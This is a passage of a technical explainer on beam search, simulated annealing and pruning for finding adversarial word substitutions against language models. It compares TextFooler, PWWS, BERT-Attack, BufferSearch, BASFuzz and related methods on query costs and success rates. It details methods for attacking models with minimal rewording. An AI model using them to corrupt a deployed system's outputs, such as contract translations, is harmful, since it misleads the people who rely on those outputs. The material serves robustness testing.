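# Beam search and simulated annealing for finding adversarial text in language models

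## The task: finding a small change of wording that breaks a model

Adversarial text is an input that someone has changed slightly, intending to keep its meaning, so that a language model's output becomes wrong. Usually a program finds these changes: it rewords the input, runs the model, scores the output and repeats. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which rewordings to try next. Beam search, simulated annealing and pruning are general techniques for making that choice, and all are much older than today's language models.

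*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from contract translation, starting with a German clause that permits a party to terminate a contract. A few words are changed in the clause and in the translation instruction, with changes about as small as the difference between "unter Bedingungen" (under conditions) and "in Fällen" (in cases). The translation software then turns the permission into an obligation. A German reader would hardly notice the rewording, but a party relying on the English translation would believe it had to terminate the contract.

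The model under test is the target model (many papers write "victim model" or "threat model"), and one call to it with one input is a query. A black-box search uses only the target model's outputs or scores, never its weights or gradients. Xiao and colleagues work in this setting because companies mostly offer large language models as closed services, and because even open models are so large that using their internals during a test is impractical. Some interfaces return the model's confidence in each label, but most commercial ones do not, as Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA*. A search that receives only the top label cannot distinguish a change that nearly altered the label from one that came nowhere close.

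The "Fuzz" in *BASFuzz* refers to fuzzing, which means testing software by automatically changing inputs and watching for failures. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, trace the first fuzzing tool to 1990. A mutation-based fuzzer starts from a valid input, called the seed, and repeatedly alters it to try to trigger a crash. A crash is obvious, but a mistranslated clause looks just like a correct one, so anyone fuzzing a language model has to define in advance what counts as a failure.

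An attack and a robustness test can run exactly the same search. An attacker wants a text that works against a system already in use and needs to stay unnoticed. This is one reason to limit queries, since many near-identical inputs can reveal the attack. A tester wants to find as many failures as possible before release, so that developers can fix them or at least know about them. The tester doesn't need to assume that anyone will attack the system. Xiao and colleagues note that ordinary users can produce the same awkward wordings by accident, and that developers often learn of the resulting errors only from complaints after deployment.

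Recent work suggests that the weakness persists. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose the rewordings, which cut accuracy on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to 2% within 20 queries. Results against generative models were more mixed, and the program beat a strong optimization-based rival in four of six settings. *LPDS* (2026) describes a beam search for harder variants of a problem that leave its logic unchanged. The search keeps 16 variants, expands each into 16 more and repeats this for 15 rounds. The tested models' median accuracy on the last set of variants is 0%, but this figure applies to the hardest variants the search could reach, not to typical rewordings.

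### The problem stated formally

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, divide an attack into a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search algorithm. The transformation says how a text may change, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints throw out results that have drifted too far from the original. Together they fix the set of allowed texts for an input $x$:

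$$S(x) = \{\,T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every constraint } j\,\}$$

A candidate is any member of this set that the search may test or keep. Constraints typically set a minimum similarity of meaning and a maximum share of changed words. For example, *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) converts both texts to vectors with a sentence encoder and requires a similarity above 0.5. Loosening a constraint enlarges the set and makes success easier, so Yoo and colleagues insist on comparing search algorithms over the same allowed texts. Otherwise, one method may have a higher success rate only because its constraints were looser.

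The search also needs an objective score, the number it tries to raise or lower, and a failure criterion, which tells it when to stop. Xiao and colleagues write the overall aim as finding the smallest change that alters the output:

$$\arg\min_{I_{adv} \in C(I_{ori})} \Delta(I_{ori}, I_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(I_{ori}) \neq F(I_{adv})$$

Here $I_{ori}$ is the original input, $I_{adv}$ the changed one, $C(I_{ori})$ the set of allowed changes, $\Delta$ the size of the change and $F$ the target model. Their search departs slightly from this formula by lowering the output quality as far as it can and relying on the allowed set to keep the changes small. Guo and colleagues add a query budget $\eta$, so a text counts only if the search finds it within $\eta$ queries. For film reviews averaging 20 words, they set budgets of 50, 100 and 150.

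An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label flips, for example when a review that the model correctly called positive is called negative after rewording. The usual objective score is the model's confidence in the right label, which the search tries to lower. Yoo and colleagues use one minus that confidence and try to raise it, which is equivalent.

A translation model outputs text rather than a label, so the condition $F(I_{ori}) \neq F(I_{adv})$, read literally, would count any difference in the English wording as a failure, even a good paraphrase. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the output with a human reference translation using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how many word sequences the two share. They count the output as a failure when BLEU drops below 0.2, a threshold they take from common practice in testing translation systems.

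BLEU starts from the precision $P_n$: of all the sequences of $n$ words in the output, the share that also occurs in the reference. The count is clipped, so an output that repeats "the" ten times gets credit only for as many as the reference contains. The score combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log P_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

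The weights $w_n$ are normally ¼ each. The factor $BP$ penalizes short outputs, because otherwise a model could score well by translating only three easy words. Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the tenant may terminate the contract in these cases" and the output has "must" in place of "may". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight two-word sequences, four of the seven three-word sequences and three of the six four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so $BP = 1$, and the score is $(8/9 \times 6/8 \times 4/7 \times 3/6)^{1/4} \approx 0.66$. This is a calculation from the formula, not a result in *BASFuzz*, but it shows that an error like the one in the contract clause can leave BLEU far above 0.2.

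BLEU turns plain text output into a graded score, so a tester can tell whether the search is making progress even when the target model returns no confidence scores. However, the tester must already have a reference translation for every input.

### Why trying every text is impossible

If a text has $W$ changeable words and each has $T$ possible replacements, every word can take $T + 1$ forms, counting the original. Yoo and colleagues give the number of changed texts as $(T+1)^W - 1$. A single sentence with 12 changeable words and 10 replacements for each therefore has $11^{12} - 1$, or about 3 × 10¹², changed versions. Searching through all of them at one second per query would take roughly 100,000 years.

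Limiting the number of changed words shrinks the search a great deal, but not enough. If at most two of the 12 words may change, 6,720 texts remain, which take under two hours to query. Allowing a third word raises the total to 226,720 texts and the time to two and a half days. These times are for a single input, and Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 inputs.

So every practical method tests only a tiny fraction of the allowed texts. Choosing which ones to test is hard because words interact, so one can't find the best replacement for each word separately and combine them. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PivotAttack*, using the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline". They held some words fixed, masked others at random and recorded how often the classifier's label stayed the same. Holding "great" fixed preserved the label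 more often than holding any other single word, but the label passed their threshold only when "great" and "character" were both held fixed. Scoring words one at a time would give no reason to pick out that pair.

### Three ways to search

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the search methods differ. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive with confidence 0.90, and the label flips once that confidence falls below 0.50. Three words may be changed, and each has one possible replacement. Word importance ranking, which orders words by how much the score changes when each is masked or deleted, ranks them one, two, three.

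| Words changed | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| one | 0.80 |
| two | 0.85 |
| three | 0.88 |
| one and two | 0.65 |
| one and three | **0.40** |
| two and three | 0.82 |
| one, two and three | 0.60 |

Only one of the seven changed texts flips the label, the one that changes words one and three and leaves word two alone.

Greedy search keeps only the best candidate at each step. Going down the ranking, it changes word one (0.80), then word two (0.65), then word three (0.60), and runs out of words. Each change lowers the score, but the model never fails. The mistake was changing word two, which looked like the best move available but ruled out the only way to make the model fail, because greedy search never revisits a choice. A more thorough greedy search, which tries every remaining word at each step instead of following the ranking, would succeed here, but its queries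 grow with the square of the text's length, and it would fail in the same way on other combinations.

Beam search keeps several candidates at each step, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. With a width of two, it keeps both the original and the text with word one changed after the first round. In the second round it chooses from four texts. It keeps the two with the lowest confidence, which are the text with words one and two changed (0.65) and the text with only word one changed (0.80), and prunes the other two. In the third round it changes word three in both remaining texts, and the confidence for the second drops to 0.40. Not counting the queries used to build the ranking, beam search used five queries and greedy search used three.

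This works only because the text with only word one changed was still a candidate in the second round. The textbook version of beam search carries forward only newly changed texts, so in this toy case every survivor of round two would have word two changed, whatever the beam width. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) noticed a related problem, that a poor first selection damages every later round. They solved it by keeping the previous round's texts as candidates in the next round, which also lets the search leave a word unchanged.

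Simulated annealing usually holds a single text, like greedy search, but it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with a probability that falls as the program lowers a number called the temperature. Suppose it has reached the text with words one and two changed, where the model's confidence is 0.65, and a random proposal restores word two, which raises the confidence to 0.80. Greedy search would reject this proposal, but annealing may accept it, and changing word three would then lower the confidence to 0.40. Because the proposals are random, the search may just as easily move to texts that don't help. *BASFuzz* combines the two methods by using a similar acceptance rule to decide which candidates enter a beam.

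Something similar happens with real sentences. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods against a classifier, using a clumsy review sentence about "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters". Two greedy methods needed three replacements to turn the label negative, and produced phrases such as "an enormous smell of empathy for its eccentric". A third greedy method changed two words. Their beam search changed only "empathy", to "pity", but it also drew on a wider pool of replacement words, which may explain the result as much as the beam search does.

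### Measures

The success rate is the share of test inputs for which the search finds a text that meets its failure criterion. Some papers instead report the target model's accuracy after the attack. If the attack runs only on inputs that the model first got right, either figure can be calculated from the other and the model's original accuracy. For example, a 95% success rate reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 4.5%.

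The share of words changed measures how small a change is. Liang and colleagues count the positions where the two texts differ and divide by the length, so $d$ changed words in a text of $L$ words give a share of $d/L$. The review sentence above has 19 words, so the share is 5.3% for Zhu and colleagues' single replacement and 15.8% for the three replacements. Xiao and colleagues average this share over successful cases only, and their inputs include the instruction as well as the text. A long instruction therefore lowers the percentage even if the change to the text stays the same.

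Perplexity stands in for fluency. A separate language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and

$$\text{PPL}(I) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

If every token has probability 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Lower perplexity means more predictable, and usually more natural, text. The value depends on the scoring model and the kind of text. Xiao and colleagues' method, run against the same 70-billion-parameter model, produced texts with an average perplexity of 181 on Czech inputs and 64 on Russian ones. Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same inputs, but mostly not for comparing results across datasets.

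Researchers measure the effort an attack takes in queries and time. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a proxy for running time, which lets them compare methods regardless of hardware. Longer texts need more queries. Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler, a widely used greedy attack, averaged 110 queries on 20-word film reviews and 733 on reviews of 215 words. Xiao and colleagues count the queries and seconds needed "to generate one successful test case". That wording leaves it unclear whether they include the effort spent on failed searches, which could make a considerable difference for a method that fails on a third of its inputs.

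### What a query costs

Much of the earlier work attacked models like BERT, a classifier from 2018 whose standard version has about 110 million parameters. Each query to such a classifier takes one pass through the network, which yields a probability for every label. A generative model produces its output one token at a time, and each token takes a separate pass. A 40-token translation by Phi-4, one of the models in *BASFuzz*, therefore takes 40 passes in sequence through a network of 14 billion parameters, about 130 times the size of BERT.

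Xiao and colleagues' figures for Phi-4 give an idea of the result. On Czech inputs a success took 284 seconds and 149 queries, which works out at 1.9 seconds per query, and the German and Russian inputs give nearly the same value. Not all of that is the target model's doing. A variant of their method that chose replacements with simpler, precomputed word vectors needed only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per query, so a good part of the 1.9 seconds probably goes on preparing candidates. (The divisions are calculations from the published averages.)

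Even at a second per query, the time adds up. The search succeeded on 64.6% of the 1,000 Czech inputs, and 646 successes at 284 seconds each take 51 hours if they run one after another. Commercial services also charge by the call or by the amount of text. Methods that were slow but usable on small classifiers become unusable at this speed. Xiao and colleagues tried genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization, which improve a whole population of texts over many rounds, but left both out of their comparison because each success took more than 500 minutes on average.

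## Choosing which words to change and what to replace them with

Before a search can begin, it needs an order in which to try the words and a list of possible replacements for each. These choices determine which texts the search can reach. They also largely determine how many queries it makes, because nearly every query is used to rank a word or score a replacement.

### Ranking the words

Many attacks follow the two-stage plan of TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The first stage deletes one word at a time, runs the target model on what remains and records how far the confidence in the right label falls. For a text $X$ with the right label $Y$, the importance of the word $w_i$ is

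$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

where $F_Y$ is the confidence in $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion alone flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with confidence 0.90 and negative with 0.10. Deleting "acting" lowers the first figure to 0.82, so "acting" scores 0.08. Deleting "great" lowers it to 0.40 and raises the second to 0.60, so "great" scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 and goes to the top of the list.

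The second stage searches greedily down this list, using one query to test each allowed replacement for a word. If several replacements flip the label, it picks the one that leaves the text closest in meaning to the original.

Ranking the words takes one query per word. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries against BERT on film reviews averaging 215 words, so ranking accounted for about a fifth of them. A generative model produces a whole output for each query, so ranking the words in a 40-word input to a translation model takes 40 translations before the search tries any replacements.

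BASFuzz replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word token, which keeps the other words in their places, and measures how far BLEU falls. Xiao and colleagues then multiply each fall by its softmax weight, where softmax turns the list of falls into positive weights that add up to one. This doesn't change the ranking of the words, because the product is proportional to $xe^x$, where $x$ is the fall in BLEU, and $xe^x$ rises wherever $x$ is above −1. Two BLEU scores can't differ by more than 1, so $x$ is never below that range.

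PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, does more work before it settles the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, argue that a word may matter a great deal to the model and still have no useful synonym. Their method first finds the best synonym for every word in the text, then ranks the words by

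$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

where $S_i$ is the fall in confidence when word $i$ is masked and $\Delta P_i^*$ is the fall that its best synonym achieves. Take a word with a masking score of 0.30 whose best synonym lowers the confidence by 0.10, and another with a masking score of 0.05 whose best synonym lowers it by 0.15. TextFooler would start with the first word. PWWS starts with the second, because $e^{0.05} \times 0.15 \approx 0.158$ is more than $e^{0.30} \times 0.10 \approx 0.135$.

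This order takes many queries because the program has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first change. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran both methods on short film reviews. PWWS took about 285 queries against each of three classifiers. TextFooler, which can stop as soon as the label flips, took between 98 and 145.

How much the ranking helps depends on how many words the search may change. When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of words and held the share of changed words fixed, BERT's accuracy on short reviews after the attack was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found a smaller effect on natural language inference, where random order raised accuracy after the attack from 7.9% to 20.2% but also changed 12.2% of the words instead of 8.8%. Ren and colleagues let the search continue until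 the label flipped or the words ran out, and ranking by masking score was then hardly better than left-to-right order. On long film reviews, one classifier's accuracy was 9.6% with the ranking and 10.0% with left-to-right order, and on news articles left-to-right order did slightly better against one of the two classifiers. The full PWWS order lowered accuracy on the film reviews to 5.5% and the share of changed words from 14.4% to 3.8%. A good ranking therefore mostly lets the search succeed with fewer changed words and stop sooner.

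Most methods also exclude stop words, which are frequent function words such as "the" and "into". TextFooler removes them only after the ranking, when it has already queried the model to score them. Its list includes "none", so the filter also blocks some swaps that could reverse a sentence's meaning. BASFuzz removes stop words at the start, which leaves six of the eight words in "Please translate the following German sentence into English".

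Xiao and colleagues write that excluding stop words from replacement shrinks the set of possible texts to $(1-\rho)^n$ of its size, for a sentence of $n$ words with a share $\rho$ of stop words. The formula doesn't follow from this filter. Excluding one word that had $T$ replacements divides the number of possible texts by $T+1$, so excluding $\rho n$ words divides it by $(T+1)^{\rho n}$. For a sentence of 20 words, eight of them stop words with ten replacements each, the number falls by a factor of 214 million, while the printed formula gives about 27,000. In practice, the filter reduces the work of a search by far less than either factor, because no search would have visited most of those texts.

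### Where the replacements come from

Word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers, arranged so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms can also end up close together because they often occur in similar contexts. For example, "good" and "bad" can both describe food. TextFooler and PivotAttack use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Liang and colleagues chose them for this reason.

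TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours of a word, each with a cosine similarity to it (how nearly the two words' vectors point in the same direction) above 0.7. It keeps only those with the same part of speech. A sentence encoder then compares the whole texts and rejects replacements that change the meaning too much. Without this last filter, the attack changed "expressive" to "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With the filter, it chose "affective" instead. The filters still miss some errors. A word's vector doesn't show which sense of the word a sentence uses, so the attack changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

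PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups English words by sense. Antonyms are less of a problem because WordNet records synonyms explicitly. Choosing the right sense is still difficult, and PWWS doesn't check meaning or grammar afterwards. In one news summary, for example, it changed "publishing tools" to "publication tools". It also replaces names of people, places and organizations with others of the same type. It picks the most frequent name that appears in texts with other labels but never in texts with the correct label. This exploits the classifier's associations between names and topics, but it may also make the sentence false.

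HowNet, another hand-built resource, describes each sense of a word with a small set of basic units of meaning called sememes. An attack can replace a word with any other word that has the same sememes. This yields more candidates than a strict list of synonyms, but some of them are words for things of the same kind rather than synonyms.

BASFuzz has to handle Czech, German and Russian, so it uses the Open Multilingual WordNet, which links wordnets in dozens of languages. For each word it collects synonyms, near-synonyms, and broader and narrower terms, such as "transport" and "car" for "vehicle". The broader and narrower terms are the riskiest, because replacing "vehicle" with "car" in a rule changes what the rule covers. An embedding model built on Google's Gemma 2 then converts the original word and its candidates into vectors, and BASFuzz keeps the ten closest. Xiao and colleagues say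 this model is sensitive to context, but their formula encodes each word by itself, so this step can remove distant candidates but can't identify which sense the sentence requires.

A masked language model, such as BERT, uses the surrounding sentence to predict which words fit a position. BERT-Attack uses one copy of BERT to propose replacements and attacks another. A single pass over the text gives the most likely words for every position, without querying the target. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible during this pass. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog".

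However, a fluent replacement can change the meaning. "Hate" fits the slot in "I like the cat" as well as "like" does, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. In sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary, and they require a minimum similarity between the whole original and altered texts. They concede that some antonyms and unrelated words still get through. On long film reviews, their method averaged 454 queries and 16 seconds per review, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler.

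### The sources compared on one model

These attacks differ in so many ways that their results don't show which source of replacements is best. Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the source and keeping the BASFuzz search and the target model, Phi-4, the same. The table gives averages over the Czech, German and Russian inputs, calculated from their published figures.

| Source of replacements | Success rate | Queries per success | Seconds per success | Words changed |
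|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 64.1% | 247 | 269 | 4.7% |
| WordNet | 58.7% | 344 | 469 | 8.0% |
| Multilingual WordNet | 64.6% | 302 | 450 | 5.4% |
| Multilingual WordNet, filtered by embeddings | 69.1% | 208 | 396 | 3.8% |

Filtering the multilingual WordNet improved every measure. It cut queries by 31% and the time per success by 12%, even though the embedding model takes time to run.

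GloVe, a widely used set of precomputed word vectors, was the fastest because finding neighbours in it takes almost no time. But it needed more queries per success than the full method: 61 more on the Czech inputs, 25 on the German and 30 on the Russian, an average of about 39. Xiao and colleagues report the Czech figure as the average.

GloVe found 93% as many failures as the full method in 63% of the time, where total time is the number of successes multiplied by the time per success. A tester running an open model on their own hardware might reasonably prefer GloVe, while someone paying for each call would choose the filtered list.

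WordNet may have come last mainly because of the language it covers, rather than the quality of its synonyms. Xiao and colleagues describe the traditional version as limited to English, and the texts to be translated were in other languages. Standard GloVe vectors are English too, so the same doubt applies to their result. The test also covers only one model.

### Discarding candidates before paying for them

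The embedding filter prunes candidates before scoring, which saves queries immediately, while pruning after scoring saves them only in later rounds. Suppose each word has 50 replacements and the search holds two texts, so a round takes 100 queries. Cutting each list to ten before scoring reduces that to 20. Scoring all 100 candidates and keeping the best two saves nothing in that round, but otherwise the next round would start from 100 texts and take 5,000 queries. BASFuzz prunes at both points and adjusts how many scored texts it keeps as the search proceeds.

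Pruning candidates before scoring them can make an attack slower or less effective if it removes ones that would have worked. When Jin and colleagues switched off TextFooler's sentence filter, the average number of queries on long reviews fell from 1,134 to 884, even though each word had more replacements to query. The search succeeded earlier, partly by using replacements the filter would have removed, such as "diction". Li and colleagues tried discarding words that BERT scored low. This saved only 14 of 454 queries, too few to justify leaving the target's accuracy one percentage point higher.

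BufferSearch prunes using what it has learned from earlier texts. Each time it replaces a word and queries the target, it records the change in confidence in a table, under the word, the right label and the replacement. When the same word appears in a later text with the same label, it sorts the recorded replacements by their average effect and takes the one 30% of the way down as a benchmark. With 50 replacements, that is the fifteenth. It then compares every other replacement with the benchmark using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than their scatter would explain:

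$$t = \frac{\bar{H}_c - \bar{H}_{pivot}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}_c^2/n_c + \hat{\sigma}_{pivot}^2/n_{pivot}}}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average fall in confidence, $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is its variance, and $n$ is the number of times the program has tried that replacement. The program sends the target model only the replacements that beat the benchmark, so at most 14 of the 50 need a query.

The test is deliberately lenient. Suppose that, over five trials each, a replacement has lowered the confidence by an average of 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the benchmark has lowered it by an average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $t$ is about 0.70. Lv and colleagues set the significance level at 0.3, which requires a $t$ of roughly 0.55, so the replacement passes. At the conventional level of 0.05, it would need about 1.87 and would fail. A rejected replacement gets no new scores,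 so a few bad early trials may exclude it for a long time.

| Texts (target model: BERT) | TextFooler | PWWS | BufferSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 145 queries, 9.5% accuracy left | 285, 18.5% | 86, 10.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 502, 0.6% | 1,812, 7.8% | 347, 1.9% |
| Long film reviews | 694, 11.2% | 3,241, 13.5% | 502, 11.7% |

Over these and two older kinds of classifier, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average, and the target kept at most 1.3 percentage points more accuracy. PWWS needed between 3.3 and 9.6 times as many queries as BufferSearch. (Lv and colleagues write "6–10 times", which their own table doesn't support.)

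BufferSearch used 40% to 47% fewer queries than TextFooler on short film reviews but only 22% to 28% fewer on long ones, because it still ranks every word in the usual way. If one ranking query per word is subtracted from the BERT totals, the reduction is 40% to 47% on all three kinds of text, so the pruning works about equally well on each. The method also needs a batch of texts with overlapping vocabulary, because the first text in which a word appears gets no benefit. Lv and colleagues tested it only on classifiers that return confidence scores.

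### Cheaper rankings

The program in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) ranks the words of the first text in the usual way, then trains a small statistical model on all past queries to predict which words lead to a successful attack. This model ranks the words of later texts without any queries. The program also narrows the choice of replacements. When a swap sharply lowers the confidence, it records the direction of that swap in the space of word vectors and, for the next word, tries only the neighbours that lie in a similar direction.

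On long film reviews, the learned ranking alone reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 430. The 704 queries saved far exceed the 215 ranking queries, so the attack must also have tried fewer replacements, even though it changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%. The direction filter alone reduced the total to 829, and the two together reduced it to 404. Li and Yang claim reductions by a factor of 3 to 30, but the largest were for a genetic algorithm that originally needed thousands of queries. For greedy search, the factor was between 1.8 and 2.8.

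More recent work tries to avoid using confidence scores. Guo and colleagues start from a text that already fools the model and count how many later successes changed each position. A softmax turns the counts into importance scores, so a few successes can put most of the weight on one position. For example, counts of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Their program, LBA, combines this weight with measures of similarity, grammar and fluency, and queries the target model only with candidates that pass a partly random test. Rejected candidates use no queries, but LBA still has to run a sentence encoder, a small language model and a grammar checker on each one.

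A more direct option with a chat model is to ask it how confident it is. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses the stated confidence in place of the missing score, including for ranking words by deletion. Against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a successful attack took an average of 27 queries on film-review sentences and 42 on news, compared with 70 and 165 for a rival method called SSPAttack. Over all attempts on the film reviews, however, the new attack averaged 23 queries and SSPAttack only 7, evidently because SSPAttack's failed attempts ended very early. The new attack still had a shorter total running time, at about 21 hours compared with 43.

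PivotAttack saves queries by skipping some texts. It first masks words at random in several copies of a text and counts how many keep their original label. With illustrative settings of 20 copies and a 5% risk of error, if all 20 keep their label, the program can conclude that the true rate is at least $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$. It skips texts above a chosen threshold because they look too stable to be worth attacking. For the rest, it uses a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among competing options, to find the group of words that best keeps the label from changing.

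With 100 queries per text, this approach succeeded on 62.2% of short film reviews against Google's Gemma 3, compared with 60.3% for the best of seven rival methods. In a separate test with 300 queries, turning off the initial screening lowered the success rate on these reviews from 49.8% to 47.9%. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to wasted queries. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a separate query budget for each text, because skipping one text would not free queries for another.

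## Keeping several candidates: beam search and the price of its width

The beam width $b$ is the number of changed texts a program builds on after it has ranked the words and listed their replacements. A larger $b$ leaves more alternatives when the leading text fails to produce an adversarial example, but it requires more queries.

### The algorithm and its worst case

In its textbook form, a beam search over word substitutions has four steps:

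1. Query the target model with the original text, rank the words, and put the original into the beam.
2. Expand: take the next word in the ranking and, in every text in the beam, swap it for each of its replacements in turn.
3. Score: query the target model with every new text, and stop if one of them meets the failure criterion.
4. Keep the $b$ new texts with the best scores as the next beam, discard the rest and go back to step 2. If no words remain, the search has failed.

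If $C_t$ is the set of new texts made in round $t$, the new beam is $B_t = \text{best}_b(C_t)$. Greedy search is the case $b = 1$.

The worst-case cost follows from counting the queries in each step. Suppose the text has $W$ changeable words with $T$ replacements each. Scoring the original takes one query, and ranking takes $W$. The first round expands only the original, so it takes $T$ queries. Each of the other $W - 1$ rounds expands $b$ texts and takes $bT$:

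$$Q = 1 + W + T + (W-1)\,b\,T$$

With 12 changeable words and 10 replacements each, this comes to $23 + 110b$, so each extra place in the beam costs 110 queries.

| Beam width | Queries to go through all 12 words | Words finished within 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 12 |
| 2 | 243 | 9 |
| 6 | 683 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,123 | 2 |

The formula gives the worst case, in which the search queries every candidate, never stops early, never reuses a stored score, and produces enough texts in the first round to fill the beam. Most real searches finish sooner because they succeed. At the 1.9 seconds per query calculated earlier for BASFuzz on Phi-4, the worst case takes about four minutes at width 1 and 22 minutes at width 6.

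The last column shows that a wider beam can find fewer failures when queries are limited. By the time greedy search has tried all 12 words, beam search with a width of 6 has tried only three.

### Letting earlier texts compete again

The textbook version can't leave a word unchanged. *BeamAttack* avoids this by letting the previous beam compete with the new texts for the $b$ places:

$$B_t = \text{best}_b(C_t \cup B_{t-1})$$

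The program already has scores for the older texts, so the worst case stays the same. Zhu and colleagues tested five widths against BERT on short film reviews:

| Beam width | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 313 |
| 7 | 92.3% | 411 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 516 |

Going from width 1 to width 10 multiplied the queries by five and raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. If both averages cover all 1,000 test texts, the wider beam found 36 more failures using about 415,000 more queries, or about 11,500 queries for each extra failure. Greedy search (width 1) needed 114 per failure. These figures are calculated from the published averages. The share of words changed fell only slightly, from 15.5% to 15.1%.

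Improving the list of replacements raised success more than widening the beam did, with fewer extra queries. When Zhu and colleagues took replacements from BERT instead of word vectors, success rose from 89.0% to 93.6% with no increase in queries. Using both sources raised it to 95.3% at 140 queries. The figures for word vectors match those at width 1, so this test apparently used greedy search throughout.

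Zhao and colleagues keep even more of the past. For short texts, they add the best new texts to the old beam without dropping anything:

$$B_t = \text{best}_b(C_t) \cup B_{t-1}$$

The beam therefore grows by $b$ texts every round. One of their main results is that their version at width 1 succeeded more often than a plain beam at width 6. But for a text with 12 changeable words, their "width 1" beam expands one text in the first round and 12 in the last, an average of 6.5. Its worst case is 793 queries, compared with 683 for the plain beam of width 6. The result therefore suggests that a mixture of old and new texts works better than a similar number of new ones, not that a beam one sixth as wide is enough.

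For long texts, Zhao and colleagues skip the ranking. Each round tries one replacement for every word, instead of every replacement for one word, starting with the closest synonyms and moving to the second closest in the next round, and so on. If this fails, the program switches to the growing beam. With $b = 3$, the method made BERT misclassify every long film review tested and averaged 1,313 queries. The most successful rival, a particle swarm attack, had a 99.8% success rate and averaged 5,246 queries, four times as many. Against three older classifiers, Zhao and colleagues' method used about 15% as many queries as the particle swarm attack.

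The beam method saves fewer queries when compared with PWWS, which used 3,009 queries against BERT on long film reviews and 2,006 on Yelp reviews, where the beam method used 1,634. On short film reviews, the beam method used more queries (403) than particle swarm (392) or PWWS (307), though it succeeded more often than either. Since it saves queries only on long texts, the savings probably come mostly from the different order in which it tries replacements, and less from the beam.

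### Width under a tight budget

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ran a beam search with only 100 queries per text and no confidence scores. To rank the words in a text, it makes as many randomly masked copies as the text has words and uses the target model to label each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the words present in each copy, and uses the weights as importance scores.

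The lack of confidence scores also makes it hard to decide which candidates to keep. The program sorts them by similarity to the original and keeps equal numbers of the most similar, the least similar and randomly chosen ones. In a test against BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries, this mixture succeeded on 39.3% of short film reviews. Keeping only the most similar candidates succeeded on 35.8%, choosing at random on 32.1%, and keeping only the least similar on 31.5%.

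As Zhu and colleagues widened the beam, the success rate rose and then fell, because the wider beams used up the queries. They settled on a width of 10. Their film reviews average 18 words, so ranking the words leaves about 80 queries for the search. With 50 replacements per word, the first word can use up to 50 of these. At width 10 the second word can need up to 500, so in the worst case the search runs out of queries before finishing that word.

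They also count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which for an 18-word review means a single word. A beam can't combine changes in such a review, but it can keep the original so that the search can try another word. The published pseudocode leaves older texts in the pool, and a rule that keeps the most similar texts will always keep the original. This may be why the two rules that did so had the best results.

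### Two predecessors of BASFuzz

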